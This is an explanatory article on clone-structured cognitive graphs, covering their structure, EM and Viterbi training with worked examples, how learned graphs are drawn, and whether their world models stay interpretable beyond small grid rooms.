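# Clone-structured cognitive graphs: can their learned world models be read?

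## What is a clone-structured cognitive graph, and what would make it readable?

A clone-structured cognitive graph (CSCG) is a probabilistic model that learns a map of an environment from a stream of observations and actions. Researchers at Vicarious AI proposed it as an account of how the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation, builds maps. The learned map is a graph of states joined by arrows, each with the probability of passing from one state to another under a given action. The model receives no coordinates or floor plan, yet a plot of the graph often looks like the room that the agent explored. Because of such results, its developers describe the model as easy to interpret, which few people would say of a large neural network. It is less clear whether this description holds beyond the small, flat rooms in which researchers have mostly tested the model.

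### Cognitive maps and ambiguous sensations

The psychologist Edward Tolman introduced the term "cognitive map" in the 1940s to explain the behaviour of rats in mazes. Nalluru, Glitz and colleagues (2026) recount in *The hippocampus as a generative model* that rats familiar with a maze could infer shortcuts to a reward, and new routes when an experimenter blocked the old ones. Tolman concluded that the animal has an internal model of its surroundings that lets it work out where an action will lead. Neural evidence came with the discovery of place cells, neurons in the rodent hippocampus that fire when the animal is at a particular location. John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel went on to describe the hippocampus itself as a cognitive map.

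The set of locations where such a cell fires is its place field. An experimenter draws the field by marking the cell's activity on a plan of the arena, at the animal's true position. Raju, Guntupalli and colleagues (2022), in *Space is a latent sequence*, point out that the animal cannot do this, because it has neither the plan nor the position. It has only a sequence of sights, smells and textures, and a sense of its own movements. Dileep George, who led the work on the CSCG, told Cashin-Garbutt (2022), in *Treating space as a sequence*, that any theory of place cells therefore has to explain how an animal gets from sequences to locations.

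An observation is *aliased* when it occurs in more than one place or context, so it does not reveal where the agent is. *Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps* (George, Rikhye and colleagues, 2021) describes a severe case, in which an agent wanders through a simulated room of 48 squares with only four colours. Each colour appears on about twelve squares, so seeing a colour does not tell the agent which square it is on. Memorising longer sequences of colours helps little, because a random walk rarely repeats a long sequence.

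### Why one state for C is too few

A Markov chain is the simplest probabilistic model of a sequence. It has one state for each observation and a table of probabilities for the next state given the current one. Earlier states don't affect these probabilities.

Suppose the world produces two sequences equally often: A, C, E and B, C, D. E always follows C when the sequence began with A, but a first-order chain cannot represent this. Its single state for C has arrows to both E and D, each with probability one half, whether C followed A or B. It therefore gives a probability of one quarter to A, C, E and the same probability to A, C, D, which never happens.

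Making two copies of C fixes this. One copy has an arrow from A and an arrow to E, and the other has an arrow from B and an arrow to D. Both copies produce the observation C, but the two legitimate sequences now have probability one half each and the impossible ones have probability zero. Hidden states like these, which produce the same observation but stand for different contexts, are called *clones*.

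This trick comes from data compression. *Data Compression Using Dynamic Markov Modelling* (Cormack and Horspool, 1987) describes a program that starts with a tiny Markov model and enlarges it while reading a file. When the program is about to enter a state that it has already reached often enough both from the current state and from other states, it splits that state in two, and each copy gathers its own counts. If the past affects what comes next, the copies' counts diverge and the predictions improve. Otherwise the extra state is wasted, which happens often. On one text file of fewer than 100,000 characters, the settings that compressed best produced more than 150,000 states. A compressor with enough memory can use a graph that large, but nobody could read it.

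A good clone model also avoids splitting an observation into more clones than it needs to predict what follows. Raju and colleagues give the example of an observation D that occurs in three sequences: A, D, E; B, D, E; and C, D, F. Three histories lead to D, but only two futures follow from it, so two clones of D are enough, one for D after A or B and the other for D after C. Ideally, clones separate histories only when those histories lead to different futures, so the graph can be far smaller than a record of everything that happened.

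### Fixing what each state looks like

The modern version of the idea rests on the hidden Markov model, a standard statistical tool in which the states themselves are out of sight. At each step the model occupies a hidden state $z_n$, which produces a visible observation $x_n$. Two tables govern it. The *transition table* gives the probability of each next hidden state, and the *emission table* gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state. For a run of $N$ steps, the probability of a particular path of hidden states together with the observations is

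$$P(\text{path and observations})=P(z_1)\,P(x_1\mid z_1)\prod_{n=2}^{N}\bigl[P(z_n\mid z_{n-1})\,P(x_n\mid z_n)\bigr].$$

The first factor is the probability of starting in $z_1$. Each factor $P(z_n\mid z_{n-1})$ comes from the transition table, and each factor $P(x_n\mid z_n)$ comes from the emission table.

A hidden Markov model with enough states can represent the two contexts of C, but training tends to get stuck on poor solutions because it has to learn simultaneously which observations each state produces and how the states connect. In *Learning higher-order sequential structure with cloned HMMs*, Dedieu, Gothoskar and colleagues (2019) decided in advance which observation each hidden state would produce, so that only the transition table had to be learned. They gave each observation several hidden states, called clones. The fixed emission table of this *cloned hidden Markov model*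 contains only ones and zeros.

Dedieu and colleagues tested the restriction on an artificial source with 24 internal states, in which a 0 guarantees a 1 eight steps later, regardless of the random symbols in between. A method that looks up recent history would have to store every possible sequence of those symbols. The cloned model recovered the source exactly with two clones per symbol, using a chain of clones to keep track of the 0. An ordinary hidden Markov model with ample states could also represent the source, but its extra flexibility led training to a solution that missed the connection.

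One drawback is that someone has to choose the number of clones before training begins, whereas the 1987 compressor added states as it ran. But this limit also forces the training procedure to use clones where they improve prediction. George illustrated this for Cashin-Garbutt with the word "bank", which starts with a set of randomly connected clones. As training proceeds, some clones come to represent the word in sentences about rivers and others in sentences about money.

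### Adding actions

A CSCG is a cloned hidden Markov model with actions. George and colleagues made the addition because an agent in a room does more than watch a sequence go by: what it sees next depends on which way it moves. Actions enter the model as bare numbers. Action 0 may be a step north, but the model gets no hint of that, and any regularity in what action 0 does has to come from the data. The joint probability of the observations and actions is

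$$P(x_1,\ldots,x_N,a_1,\ldots,a_{N-1})=\sum_{\text{paths}}P(z_1)\,P(z_2,a_1\mid z_1)\,P(z_3,a_2\mid z_2)\cdots P(z_N,a_{N-1}\mid z_{N-1}).$$

Here $x_n$ is the observation at step $n$, $a_n$ is the action the agent takes after it, and $z_n$ is the hidden state. The sum runs over every path of clones that could have produced the observations, so each $z_n$ must be a clone of $x_n$. The emission factors do not appear because each equals one on such a path. Every factor after $P(z_1)$ has the form $P(z_{n+1},a_n\mid z_n)$, the probability that an agent in state $z_n$ takes action $a_n$ and ends up in $z_{n+1}$.

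A corridor of three squares, coloured grey, white and grey, illustrates the formula. Grey needs two clones, $g_1$ for the left end and $g_2$ for the right, and white needs one, $w$. The agent starts at either end with equal probability, turns back whenever it reaches an end, and goes left or right from the middle with equal probability. Suppose it sees grey, steps right, sees white, steps right again and sees grey. Four clone paths fit the colours, since each grey could be either clone. Only the path $g_1, w, g_2$ also fits the actions, and its probability is ½ × 1 × ½, or one quarter. The first grey was ambiguous when the agent saw it, but the first step right identified it as the left end.

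Raju and colleagues split each of these factors into a product, $P(z_{n+1}\mid z_n,a_n)\,P(a_n\mid z_n)$. The first term describes where an action leads, and the second describes how often the explorer chose that action. In the corridor, a step right from white always reaches the right-hand grey square, so the probability of one half reflects only how often the agent chose to go right. If a table combines the two terms, someone reading the map can't tell whether a low probability means that a passage is unreliable or only that the explorer seldom took it. Training must also fill in the table from a long walk without ever observing the hidden states, which is a separate problem.

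The model has two names, both abbreviated CSCG. George and colleagues (2021) called it a clone-structured *cognitive* graph. Raju and colleagues (2022) changed "cognitive" to *causal*, which fits a graph whose arrows give the results of actions, and Raju, Guntupalli and colleagues (2024) kept "causal" when the work appeared in *Science Advances*. *Differentiable Clone-Structured Causal Graphs* (Nikzad, Sarbishegi and colleagues, 2026) uses both names.

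### The claim of interpretability

George and colleagues expected in 2021 that the model would be useful in neuroscience and artificial intelligence because it yields "explicit representations that are easy to interpret and manipulate". Dedieu and colleagues had drawn a similar contrast in 2019 between hidden Markov models and recurrent neural networks, whose internal representations they called inscrutable. Nikzad and colleagues argue more specifically that researchers can extract a map from a neural network after training, but the network still computes with its dense internal activity. In a CSCG, the transition table is the map, and the model uses it to predict and plan.

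The claim now has some practical importance. *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* (McCaleb, 2026) announced in February 2026 that George would leave Google DeepMind to become head of AI at the Astera Institute, which McCaleb co-founded. Astera has committed more than a billion dollars over the next decade to brain-inspired research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human ability, and wants the result to be safe and aligned with human values. McCaleb listed the lack of any reliable way to interpret why current systems make their decisions as one of their unsolved problems. Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla, a co-author of the CSCG papers, moved with George to lead the development of world models, the internal models an agent uses to predict the effects of its actions.

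McCaleb does not mention the CSCG, so the link is through the people involved and their general approach. Still, Astera's earlier programme description, *AGI Program*, argued that some paths to AGI are probably safer than others, and that it would be valuable to learn whether a particular brain-like design is much safer or more dangerous than the alternatives. A readable world model would count in a design's favour because people could inspect what the system expects before it acts, but only if the model stays readable in the kind of world where such a system would operate.

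### Three tests of readability

George and colleagues do not define "easy to interpret", and the phrase is too vague to test. Under a stricter standard, a model is readable if a person can draw it, say what its states stand for, and predict its behaviour from the drawing.

A CSCG with 100 hidden states and four actions has 40,000 entries in its transition table, so anyone drawing the graph has to decide which entries to draw as arrows. The picture is readable if it is legible and keeps the transitions that matter to the model's behaviour, even if they make it less tidy. Where the true layout is available, Nikzad and colleagues count how many of the real connections between places the learned graph contains, and how many false ones.

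The fixed emission table supplies half of each state's label, because a given state always produces the same colour, say brown. The other half is which brown square the state stands for. That depends on the state's connections, and researchers usually determine it by plotting the state's place field using the agent's true position. Nikzad and colleagues measure how consistently a state matches one square and call this purity. If a state is active 98 times in one square and twice in others, its purity is 0.98. A text has no floor plan, so a person would have to infer the label from the contexts in which the state occurs.

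Prediction is the most demanding of the three. A person should be able to trace a route on the drawing and say what the model will predict at the end of it, which path it will plan to a goal, or what it will do if someone deletes an arrow. Nikzad and colleagues use a related measure, the share of cases in which the most probable next place for a given action matches the true one. Their measure compares the model with the world, whereas readability compares a person's forecast with the model. A CSCG that has wrongly merged two corners of a room is a bad map, but it is still readable if the drawing shows the merger clearly and a person can foresee the mistakes it will cause.

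### The model or the room?

Two explanations could account for the pictures. The first is the form of the model. Its states are discrete, each is tied to a single observation, and any information about the past is held in the probabilities of the clones, so there is no dense activity vector to decode. On this view, a CSCG should remain readable when the environment is large, irregular or not spatial.

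The other explanation is that the rooms made the picture readable. Each square in a grid has at most four neighbours, the whole layout fits on a sheet of paper, and the person judging the picture already knows what it should look like. Any model that learned the right connections might give an equally pleasing plot. George and colleagues stress that a CSCG contains no assumptions about Euclidean geometry or two-dimensional maps. They rightly present this as a strength, but it also implies that the flatness of the picture came from the room. Nikzad and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the model, say its successes so far have been in static and relatively small environments. Nalluru and colleagues raise a similar worry about the brain. They note that activity recorded on a straight track is easy to plot as a path through space, whereas activity during a conversation may be harder to interpret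 because it does not map readily onto space and time.

Researchers can separate the explanations by varying one thing at a time. If a CSCG trained on larger worlds or English text learns a tangled graph, then the form of the model is not sufficient for readability. If a neural network trained in the same rooms learns an equally clear map, then the form is not necessary. It is also possible that the clones make the right graph learnable and the small room makes it readable.

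## How does the model learn its graph?

The transition table has to be learned from a record that contains only the agent's observations and actions. If the record also included the hidden state at each step, we could calculate each entry by counting how often the agent left state $u$ by action $a$ and arrived in state $v$, then dividing by the number of times it left $u$. Without the hidden states, we have to infer which clone was active at each step, and that inference requires the same table we are trying to fill in.

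Expectation maximization (EM) gets around this by starting with a random transition table. It uses the table to estimate which clones the agent probably visited, computes a new table from those estimated visits, and repeats. In hidden Markov models, this procedure is called the Baum–Welch algorithm.

### What the designer supplies

Observations have to come from a discrete list, such as four colours or the letters of the alphabet. When the agent sees visual patches instead, Raju and colleagues use a vector quantizer, a program that replaces each view with an entry from a fixed list. Nikzad and colleagues use gradient descent instead of EM so that a neural network can learn the list from images. Actions also come from a discrete list.

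The designer then chooses how many clones each observation gets, which fixes the emission table. Published models use round numbers, usually larger than necessary. George and colleagues gave each observation 20 clones in a room where seven would have been enough, and 40 in a maze of sixteen connected rooms. Raju and colleagues used 50. *Bridging Cognitive Maps* (2023) describes an agent with one CSCG for a maze and another for the rule that determines where rewards appear. The maze model had 20 clones per observation, and the rule model had 10 when there was one rule to learn and 32 when there were three.

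A model with too few clones has to merge places that differ, and one with too many can memorise, since one clone for every occurrence of a symbol would let it store the whole sequence. Dedieu and colleagues suggest giving each symbol clones in proportion to how often it appears, which requires no knowledge of the environment beyond the data. For one room, Nikzad and colleagues instead chose the numbers by hand. The room had 36 squares, and the 16 in the middle all showed the same digit. They gave that digit 20 clones and each border digit four, which cut the model from 201 states to 57 without losing any of the room's connections. This is a sensible reduction, but it relies on knowing something about the floor plan that the model is supposed to discover.

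Starting with one clone per observation and adding more whenever that improves prediction can fail, even on a very simple source. Dedieu and colleagues give the example of a source that repeatedly emits either "ab" or "(ab)" at random. A good model needs two clones of a and two of b, one pair for inside the brackets and one for outside. Splitting only a doesn't improve prediction, because b follows a in both contexts. Splitting only b doesn't help either, because the single a carries no information about which b should come next. Both must be split at once, so a procedure that tries one split at a time will never find this model. EM finds it readily if the spare clones are there from the start.

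Training then adjusts only the transitions and the probabilities of starting in each state. The model has no built-in geometry, so at first any state may lead to any other under any action. It also has no built-in rule that a step north followed by a step south returns the agent to the same square. It has to learn the effect of each action separately for each state, which takes a lot of data. In the 50,000-step walk that George and colleagues used for their four-colour room of 48 squares, the agent would have tried each possible move from each square a few hundred times.

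### One round of EM

Let $\pi(u)$ be the current estimate of the probability that the walk starts in state $u$, and let $T(u,a,v)$ be the current estimate of the transition table's entry $P(z_{n+1}=v,a_n=a\mid z_n=u)$. Let $C(x_n)$ be the set of clones of the observation $x_n$.

The E-step (for "expectation") makes two passes over the data. The forward pass computes $\alpha_n(u)$, the probability of everything recorded up to step $n$ together with the agent being in $u$ at that step:

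$$\alpha_1(u)=\pi(u),\qquad \alpha_{n+1}(v)=\sum_{u\in C(x_n)}\alpha_n(u)\,T(u,a_n,v).$$

The backward pass starts at the end of the walk and computes $\beta_n(u)$, the probability of everything recorded after step $n$ if the agent was in $u$:

$$\beta_N(u)=1,\qquad \beta_n(u)=\sum_{v\in C(x_{n+1})}T(u,a_n,v)\,\beta_{n+1}(v).$$

These quantities are often called messages, because each step passes its result to the next. Multiplying them gives the probability that the agent was in $u$ at step $n$, and the probability that it went from $u$ to $v$ between steps $n$ and $n+1$, in light of the whole walk:

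$$\gamma_n(u)=\frac{\alpha_n(u)\,\beta_n(u)}{\sum_{u'}\alpha_n(u')\,\beta_n(u')},\qquad \xi_n(u,v)=\frac{\alpha_n(u)\,T(u,a_n,v)\,\beta_{n+1}(v)}{\sum_{u',v'}\alpha_n(u')\,T(u',a_n,v')\,\beta_{n+1}(v')}.$$

In the corridor of grey, white and grey squares, the backward pass identifies the first grey as the left end. With the correct table, the forward message at the first step is one half for each grey clone. The backward message is one half for the left-hand clone and zero for the right-hand one, so their product is nonzero only for the left-hand clone.

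The M-step (for "maximization") treats these probabilities as fractional counts. If the agent went from $u$ to $v$ with probability 0.3 at some step, that step adds 0.3 to the count for the transition. The new table is the total for each transition divided by the total for all departures from the same state:

$$\pi(u)=\gamma_1(u),\qquad T(u,k,v)=\frac{\sum_{n:\,a_n=k}\xi_n(u,v)}{\sum_{k'}\sum_{v'}\sum_{n:\,a_n=k'}\xi_n(u,v')}.$$

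George and colleagues write the same equations in blocks, one for each combination of observation, action and next observation. They divide by the total departures across all actions, so the table also reflects how often the explorer chose each action. *Graph schemas as abstractions for transfer learning, inference, and planning* (2023) instead defines the table separately for each action.

Each round either raises the likelihood, which is the probability that the model assigns to the recorded walk, or leaves it unchanged. Training stops when the improvement becomes negligible or after a set number of rounds. EM gives a single estimate for each transition and, as George and colleagues acknowledge, ignores how uncertain that estimate is. An arrow in the graph based on two crossings can therefore look exactly like one based on two thousand.

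### Two clones of C, worked by hand

The sequences A, C, E and B, C, D are short enough to work through by hand. They occur equally often and involve no actions. C has two clones, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and the other letters have one each. Suppose the starting table gives $P(C_1\mid A)=0.6$ and $P(C_1\mid B)=0.4$, and that each clone of C leads to D or E with equal probability.

In the first round, the path from A to E through $C_1$ has weight 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and the path through $C_2$ has weight 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. The probability that the C in A, C, E is $C_1$ is therefore 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. The same calculation for B, C, D gives 0.40. So for every pair of sequences, $C_1$ receives 0.6 of a visit that ends in E and 0.4 of a visit that ends in D. The M-step then sets $P(E\mid C_1)=0.6$ and, by symmetry, $P(D\mid C_2)=0.6$.

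The outgoing arrows were equal at the start, but now the arrow from $C_1$ to E is larger than the one from $C_2$ to E, just as the arrow from A to $C_1$ is larger than the one from A to $C_2$. In the second round, the weights for A, C, E are 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 through $C_1$ and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 through $C_2$, so the probability of $C_1$ rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 0.69. The M-step sets both arrows along the $C_1$ path to 0.69, and the next round multiplies them again.

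| Round | Probability that the C in A, C, E is $C_1$ | Probability of A, C, E under the new table | Probability of A, C, D under the new table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.498 | 0.002 |

From the second round on, each round squares the odds in favour of $C_1$, from 3:2 to 9:4 to 81:16, so a slight preference quickly becomes a near-certainty. The procedure separates the contexts because doing so makes the data more probable, not because it is instructed to.

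If every choice starts at exactly one half, both paths for A, C, E have weight 0.25, so the E-step assigns half a visit to each clone. The M-step then gives each clone equal arrows to D and E, which is the table it started with. The clones never separate, and the impossible sequence A, C, D keeps its probability of one quarter. But with starting values of 0.51 and 0.49, the probability of $C_1$ passes 0.99 in the eighth round. Random starting values supply this kind of small difference.

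The starting values also determine which clone is used for which sequence. If they had been 0.4 and 0.6, $C_2$ would have been used for A, C, E. The numbering of the clones is therefore arbitrary, and anyone who has labelled the states of one trained model has to label them again after retraining.

### Getting stuck

An even start is easy to avoid, but a local optimum is harder. A local optimum is a table that no small change can improve, although a very different table would be much better. EM never makes the table worse, so it cannot leave a local optimum.

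Dedieu and colleagues measured the problem on their artificial source, in which a 0 guarantees a 1 eight steps later and a 2 guarantees a 3. They scored each model by the average number of bits needed to encode each symbol using its predictions, and the best possible score was 0.444. Over ten runs, an ordinary hidden Markov model and a cloned model trained with standard EM both averaged 0.556, so fixing the emissions was not enough on this task. The difference is one extra bit in every nine symbols, which is what a model needs if it guesses between 1 and 3 once per cycle, even though the earlier symbol has already determined the answer.

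The cloned model succeeded with a variant called online EM, which averaged 0.446. It divides the sequence into batches and updates the table after each one, instead of waiting until the end. A running total $A$ carries the expected counts forward:

$$A^{(b)}=\lambda A^{(b-1)}+(1-\lambda)\sum_{n\in\text{batch }b}\xi_n.$$

Dividing each row of $A^{(b)}$ by its sum gives the table for the next batch. $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how slowly the weight of old batches decays. Dedieu and colleagues used batches of 400 symbols and $\lambda=0.9$, so a batch lost half its weight after about seven more. Online EM was designed for streams too long to store and for worlds whose statistics change. Its benefit here seems to come from the more frequent updates, but it is not always better than standard EM. On the hardest of their tests with nested brackets, online EM scored 1.240 bits per symbol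 and standard EM scored 1.191, where the best possible score was 1.161.

In *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience*, Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues (2026) still use ordinary EM to learn the map of a maze with 105 locations and six colours. To learn during a task, they update a running count of transitions after every observation. A backward pass over a sliding window of the last ten observations can correct earlier guesses about which clone was active.

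Spare clones also help EM avoid poor solutions. In a longer version of the artificial source, two clones per symbol are enough in theory, but Dedieu and colleagues allowed up to four. Even then, online EM found the best solution from only some random starts.

The remaining remedy is to start again with new random values, many times if necessary. For the maze of sixteen rooms, George and colleagues used 1,000 random restarts. Researchers can choose among the runs by likelihood, without consulting a floor plan. If they chose the run with the tidiest drawing instead, they would be putting the geometry in by hand, and the drawing would not count as evidence. Ordinary hidden Markov models are also hard to train from random starting values. *Partial Reinitialisation for Optimisers* (2015) uses a random string of 128 bits as a benchmark for them. A model with 128 states can reproduce the string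 with certainty, but that solution is hard to find from random tables.

Dedieu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each round of EM shrinks the distance to the best table by a constant factor, down to a small residual error. One of the assumptions implies that a round of EM brings any two candidate tables closer together. The C example violates this, because an even table stays where it is while a nearly even one moves away from it. The guarantee can therefore apply only when EM starts close to a good solution, and random starting values aren't guaranteed to be close.

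### Pseudocounts and Viterbi training

EM can never revive a transition once its probability reaches zero, because its expected count will be zero in every later round. A zero is also risky after training, since a single unexpected step would make the entire walk impossible under the model. George and colleagues deal with both problems by adding a small constant $\kappa$, the pseudocount, to every expected count before normalising:

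$$T(u,k,v)=\frac{\kappa+\sum_{n:\,a_n=k}\xi_n(u,v)}{\sum_{k'}\sum_{v'}\left(\kappa+\sum_{n:\,a_n=k'}\xi_n(u,v')\right)}.$$

They used pseudocounts between 0.002 and 0.01 for their rooms. If the sequences A-C-E and B-C-D each occurred 50 times, a pseudocount of 0.01 would give the unseen sequence A-C-D a probability of about one in 5,000.

The pseudocount also tends to eliminate redundant clones. Suppose two clones stand for the same square, where the next step is always the same, and the pseudocounts in each row add up to one imaginary visit. A clone with 99 real visits predicts the next step with a probability of about 0.99, while a clone with one real visit predicts it with a probability of about 0.5. The E-step then favours the busier clone, which ends up with all the visits. This is probably why George and colleagues found that the pseudocount removed duplicates in their 20-clone room.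 However, the pseudocount also leaves a faint arrow from every state to every other, which makes the graph harder to read, so they often switched it off for a final stage of training.

That final stage was usually *Viterbi training*. EM weighs every possible path of clones, while Viterbi training finds the most probable path, a step called Viterbi decoding. It then counts the transitions on that path as if they had certainly happened, and repeats. Training usually stops when the most probable path no longer changes (*Efficient algorithms for training the parameters of hidden Markov models*, 2009).

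In the C example, Viterbi training needs just one round. The best path for A, C, E goes through $C_1$ and the best path for B, C, D goes through $C_2$, so the new table separates the two contexts completely. But if the starting values had been $P(C_1\mid A)=0.6$ and $P(C_1\mid B)=0.55$, both best paths would go through $C_1$. Neither would visit $C_2$, and the two contexts would stay merged permanently. EM recovers from the same start. The probability of $C_1$ in B, C, D falls from 0.55 to 0.52, then to 0.47 and 0.38, while the probability in A, C, E rises. This is a good reason to run EM first and use Viterbi training only to finish.

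Statisticians have similar reservations. *Adjusted Viterbi training for hidden Markov models* (2007) reports that Viterbi training's estimates are generally biased and need not approach the true values even with unlimited data. That paper concerns emission tables, which a CSCG does not learn. In *Comparative Analysis of Viterbi Training and Maximum Likelihood Estimation for HMMs*, Allahverdyan and Galstyan (2013) studied a model closer to a CSCG, with three hidden states, two of which produce the same symbol. In the version they solved in full, the transition table had four unknown numbers, but the data determined only three combinations of them, so infinitely many tables had the same maximal likelihood. Viterbi training converged faster than EM and chose a sparse table by setting the undetermined numbers to zero. When the data did determine the whole table, Viterbi training was generally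 less accurate than EM.

Spare clones also leave the learned graph underdetermined, which affects how readable it is. Two clones that represent the same square can split its visits in any proportion without changing the model's predictions, so likelihood alone does not favour a graph with one state per square over one with several. George and colleagues report that EM recovered the layout of the 20-clone room almost perfectly, and that Viterbi training then made it perfect, with no duplicate clones. Dedieu and colleagues also noticed that EM tends to use more clones than necessary. Some of the finished map's tidiness thus comes from the pseudocount and Viterbi training, which both favour simpler graphs.

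### Time and memory

Fixing the emissions means training takes much less computation. In an ordinary hidden Markov model with $H$ states, any state could have produced any observation, so each step of the forward and backward passes has to consider all $H^2$ pairs of states, and the computation over $N$ steps grows as $H^2N$. In a cloned model with $M$ clones per observation, only $M$ states could have produced each observation, so each step considers only $M^2$ pairs and the computation grows as $M^2N$.

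With $E$ different observations, $H=ME$, so the saving is a factor of $E^2$. Dedieu and colleagues trained models of English with 30,000 states for 27 characters (26 letters and the space). If they had divided the states evenly, each step would have involved about 1.2 million pairs instead of 900 million. In a room with four colours, the saving is only a factor of 16. Models of more ambiguous worlds need more clones and benefit less from this shortcut.

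Memory benefits less. The messages take up $MN$ numbers instead of $HN$, and online EM reduces this further by handling one batch at a time. But the transition table still has up to $H^2$ entries, or $H^2$ per action in a CSCG, so doubling the clone budget quadruples the table's size. Raju and colleagues trained one model on a room of 49 squares in which the agent saw a patch of floor that depended on its position and heading. With 117 different views, 50 clones per view and three actions, the model has 5,850 states and a full table of more than 100 million entries, although the finished map needs only 196 states, one for each heading in each square.

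A program does not need to store the whole table, because it can leave out the block of entries for any pair of observations that never occur in succession. George and colleagues show that it can handle the pseudocount separately, without filling in those blocks. In the 49-square room, 196 states and three actions allow at most 588 transitions, so nearly all of the 41,067 blocks could be left out. In a room with only a few colours, almost every colour eventually follows every other, so there is little to leave out. The worst case is therefore a large, repetitive world, where the table can outgrow the available memory.

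## How is a learned graph turned into a picture, and how far can the picture be trusted?

A trained CSCG is a table of probabilities that doesn't look like a room until someone draws it. Drawing it means deciding which states and transitions to include, where to put them on the page and how to label them. Any of these decisions can make the picture differ from the model.

### From a walk to a drawing

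The four-colour room has 48 squares, arranged six by eight. George and colleagues trained the model on their 50,000-step walk through it. They gave each colour 20 clones, more than it needed, and ran EM for 1,000 rounds with a pseudocount of 0.002.

They then applied Viterbi decoding to the walk. The most probable path used only 48 states, the fewest that can give every square its own state. Viterbi training then refined this solution.

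A short Python program converted the transition table into a directed graph, with clones as nodes and transitions as arrows. A film of the map forming during training shows only the transitions on the path decoded from the walk after each round of EM. Each node was drawn in the colour its clone produces. The free software library igraph then computed the positions of the nodes. None of these steps used the floor plan.

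A reader can check such a graph by counting each node's neighbours, without looking at the graph's shape. A six-by-eight grid has 82 connections between neighbouring squares. Its four corner squares have two neighbours each, the 20 other squares along the walls have three, and the 24 interior squares have four. If the learned graph has 48 nodes with these numbers of neighbours, that is good evidence for a grid. These connections take up a small part of the table. With 48 states and four actions, the table has 9,216 possible entries, and only 164 of them, two for each connection, describe a real move from one square to another.

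The caption of the published drawing doesn't quite fit the count of 48. In it, George and colleagues describe some of the brown nodes as redundant and attribute this to "slight imperfections in learning". But if 48 states cover 48 squares with one state each, none can be redundant. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The drawing may show a run, or a stage of training, with a few extra states. George and colleagues also say that the redundant nodes do not affect the model's behaviour, which is plausible but depends on what "redundant" means.

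### What the layout adds

George and colleagues name the library, igraph, but not the layout method. If the user doesn't choose a method, igraph picks one based on the number of nodes and edges. The standard options in igraph's *Visualisation of graphs* include the Kamada–Kawai and Fruchterman–Reingold layouts. Both are force-directed, meaning that they treat the graph as a physical object and let it settle.

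In the Kamada–Kawai layout, an imaginary spring joins every pair of nodes, including pairs with no arrow between them. The spring's natural length is proportional to the number of steps on the shortest route between the two nodes. The program moves the nodes around to reduce the total energy of the springs:

$$E=\sum_{i<j}\frac{1}{d_{ij}^{2}}\bigl(\lVert p_i-p_j\rVert-L\,d_{ij}\bigr)^2.$$

Here $p_i$ is the position of node $i$ on the page, $d_{ij}$ is the number of steps between nodes $i$ and $j$, and $L$ is the length of one step on the page. Dividing by $d_{ij}^2$ weakens the springs between distant nodes. In the Fruchterman–Reingold layout, all nodes instead repel each other like electric charges, while springs pull connected nodes together.

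The energy depends only on the distances between nodes, so rotating, shifting or flipping the whole drawing doesn't change it. The picture therefore can't show which way is north or distinguish a room from its mirror image. The transition table contains this information because it has separate entries for each action. Plain arrows leave it out, but colouring them by action would restore it.

Lengths and angles are also unreliable. In a loop of four places, each place is one step from its two neighbours and two steps from the place opposite. No flat drawing can match all these distances, since a square with sides of length 1 has diagonals of 1.41 instead of 2. The best square under the formula has sides of 1.08 and diagonals of 1.53, so every distance in it is wrong. In the 48-square room, opposite corners are 12 steps apart but only 8.6 squares apart in a straight line. The springs between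 them push the corners outwards, which tends to make a regular grid look bowed.

According to igraph's reference manual, most layout functions aim for an arrangement that "visually pleases the human eye". A tidy picture can still be evidence about the graph, because the program can only work with the connections it receives. If the learned graph contained one false arrow between opposite corners of the room, the distance between them would drop from 12 steps to one, and the layout would curl the grid to bring them together. A flat grid is therefore good evidence that the graph has no false long-distance connections.

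Small errors in the graph are much harder to see. If the graph lacks one connection between two neighbouring squares in the middle of the room, the route between them grows from one step to three, but the picture barely changes. The layout program can also draw a perfect graph badly, because it may settle into an arrangement with a fold that no small movement can undo. Running the program again from different starting positions will often show whether a tangle comes from the graph or the drawing.

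### Arrows left out of the picture

A drawing is legible only if it omits the faint arrows that remain after training. In July 2026, Nikzad and colleagues measured how much it matters which arrows are left out, though their main aim was to let a CSCG learn from images. Their version, gradCSCG, uses gradient descent, which gradually adjusts the whole table to make the recorded walks more probable.

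The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each place in a grid world had a digit, and the agent saw a newly sampled image of that digit on every visit. It had to recognise different images as the same digit, then work out which of several places with that digit it was in.

A neural network handled the first task. It compressed each image to 32 numbers and compared them with a small set of learned codes. The nearest code served as the observation, and a second network tried to reconstruct the image from it. Choosing the nearest code is an all-or-nothing step that blocks the gradient, so during joint training the sequence model received a probability $\rho_n(k)$ for each code $k$ instead. The forward pass becomes

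$$\alpha_{n+1}(v)=\rho_{n+1}(\omega(v))\sum_u \alpha_n(u)\,T(u,a_n,v),$$

where $\omega(v)$ is the code that state $v$ produces, and $T(u,a,v)$ is here the probability of reaching $v$ from $u$ given action $a$. If one code has a probability of one, this is the ordinary forward pass. Otherwise, small changes in the image network change the probability of the walk, so the attempt to learn a map also helps to train the network that recognises the digits.

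When the image network and the map were trained together, the network tended to assign the same code to every image. The map's part of the training objective grows with the length of the walk, so it overwhelmed the image reconstruction, and a sequence of identical codes is very easy to predict. Nikzad and colleagues prevented this by averaging the map's part over the steps, introducing it gradually, and penalising uneven use of the codes. They also trained the image network alone beforehand and froze it for the last stage. An optional setting gave the network the correct digit labels during the early stage, though they report that it can learn suitable codes without them.

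They tested four worlds, all modelled on earlier CSCG experiments. The smallest was a four-by-four room in which each of four digits appeared four times. The others were a set of narrow corridors, the six-by-six room with a uniform middle, and a pair of rooms that shared a three-by-three patch. In each world, the agent took four to ten random walks of 10,000 steps, and the scores came from a separate walk.

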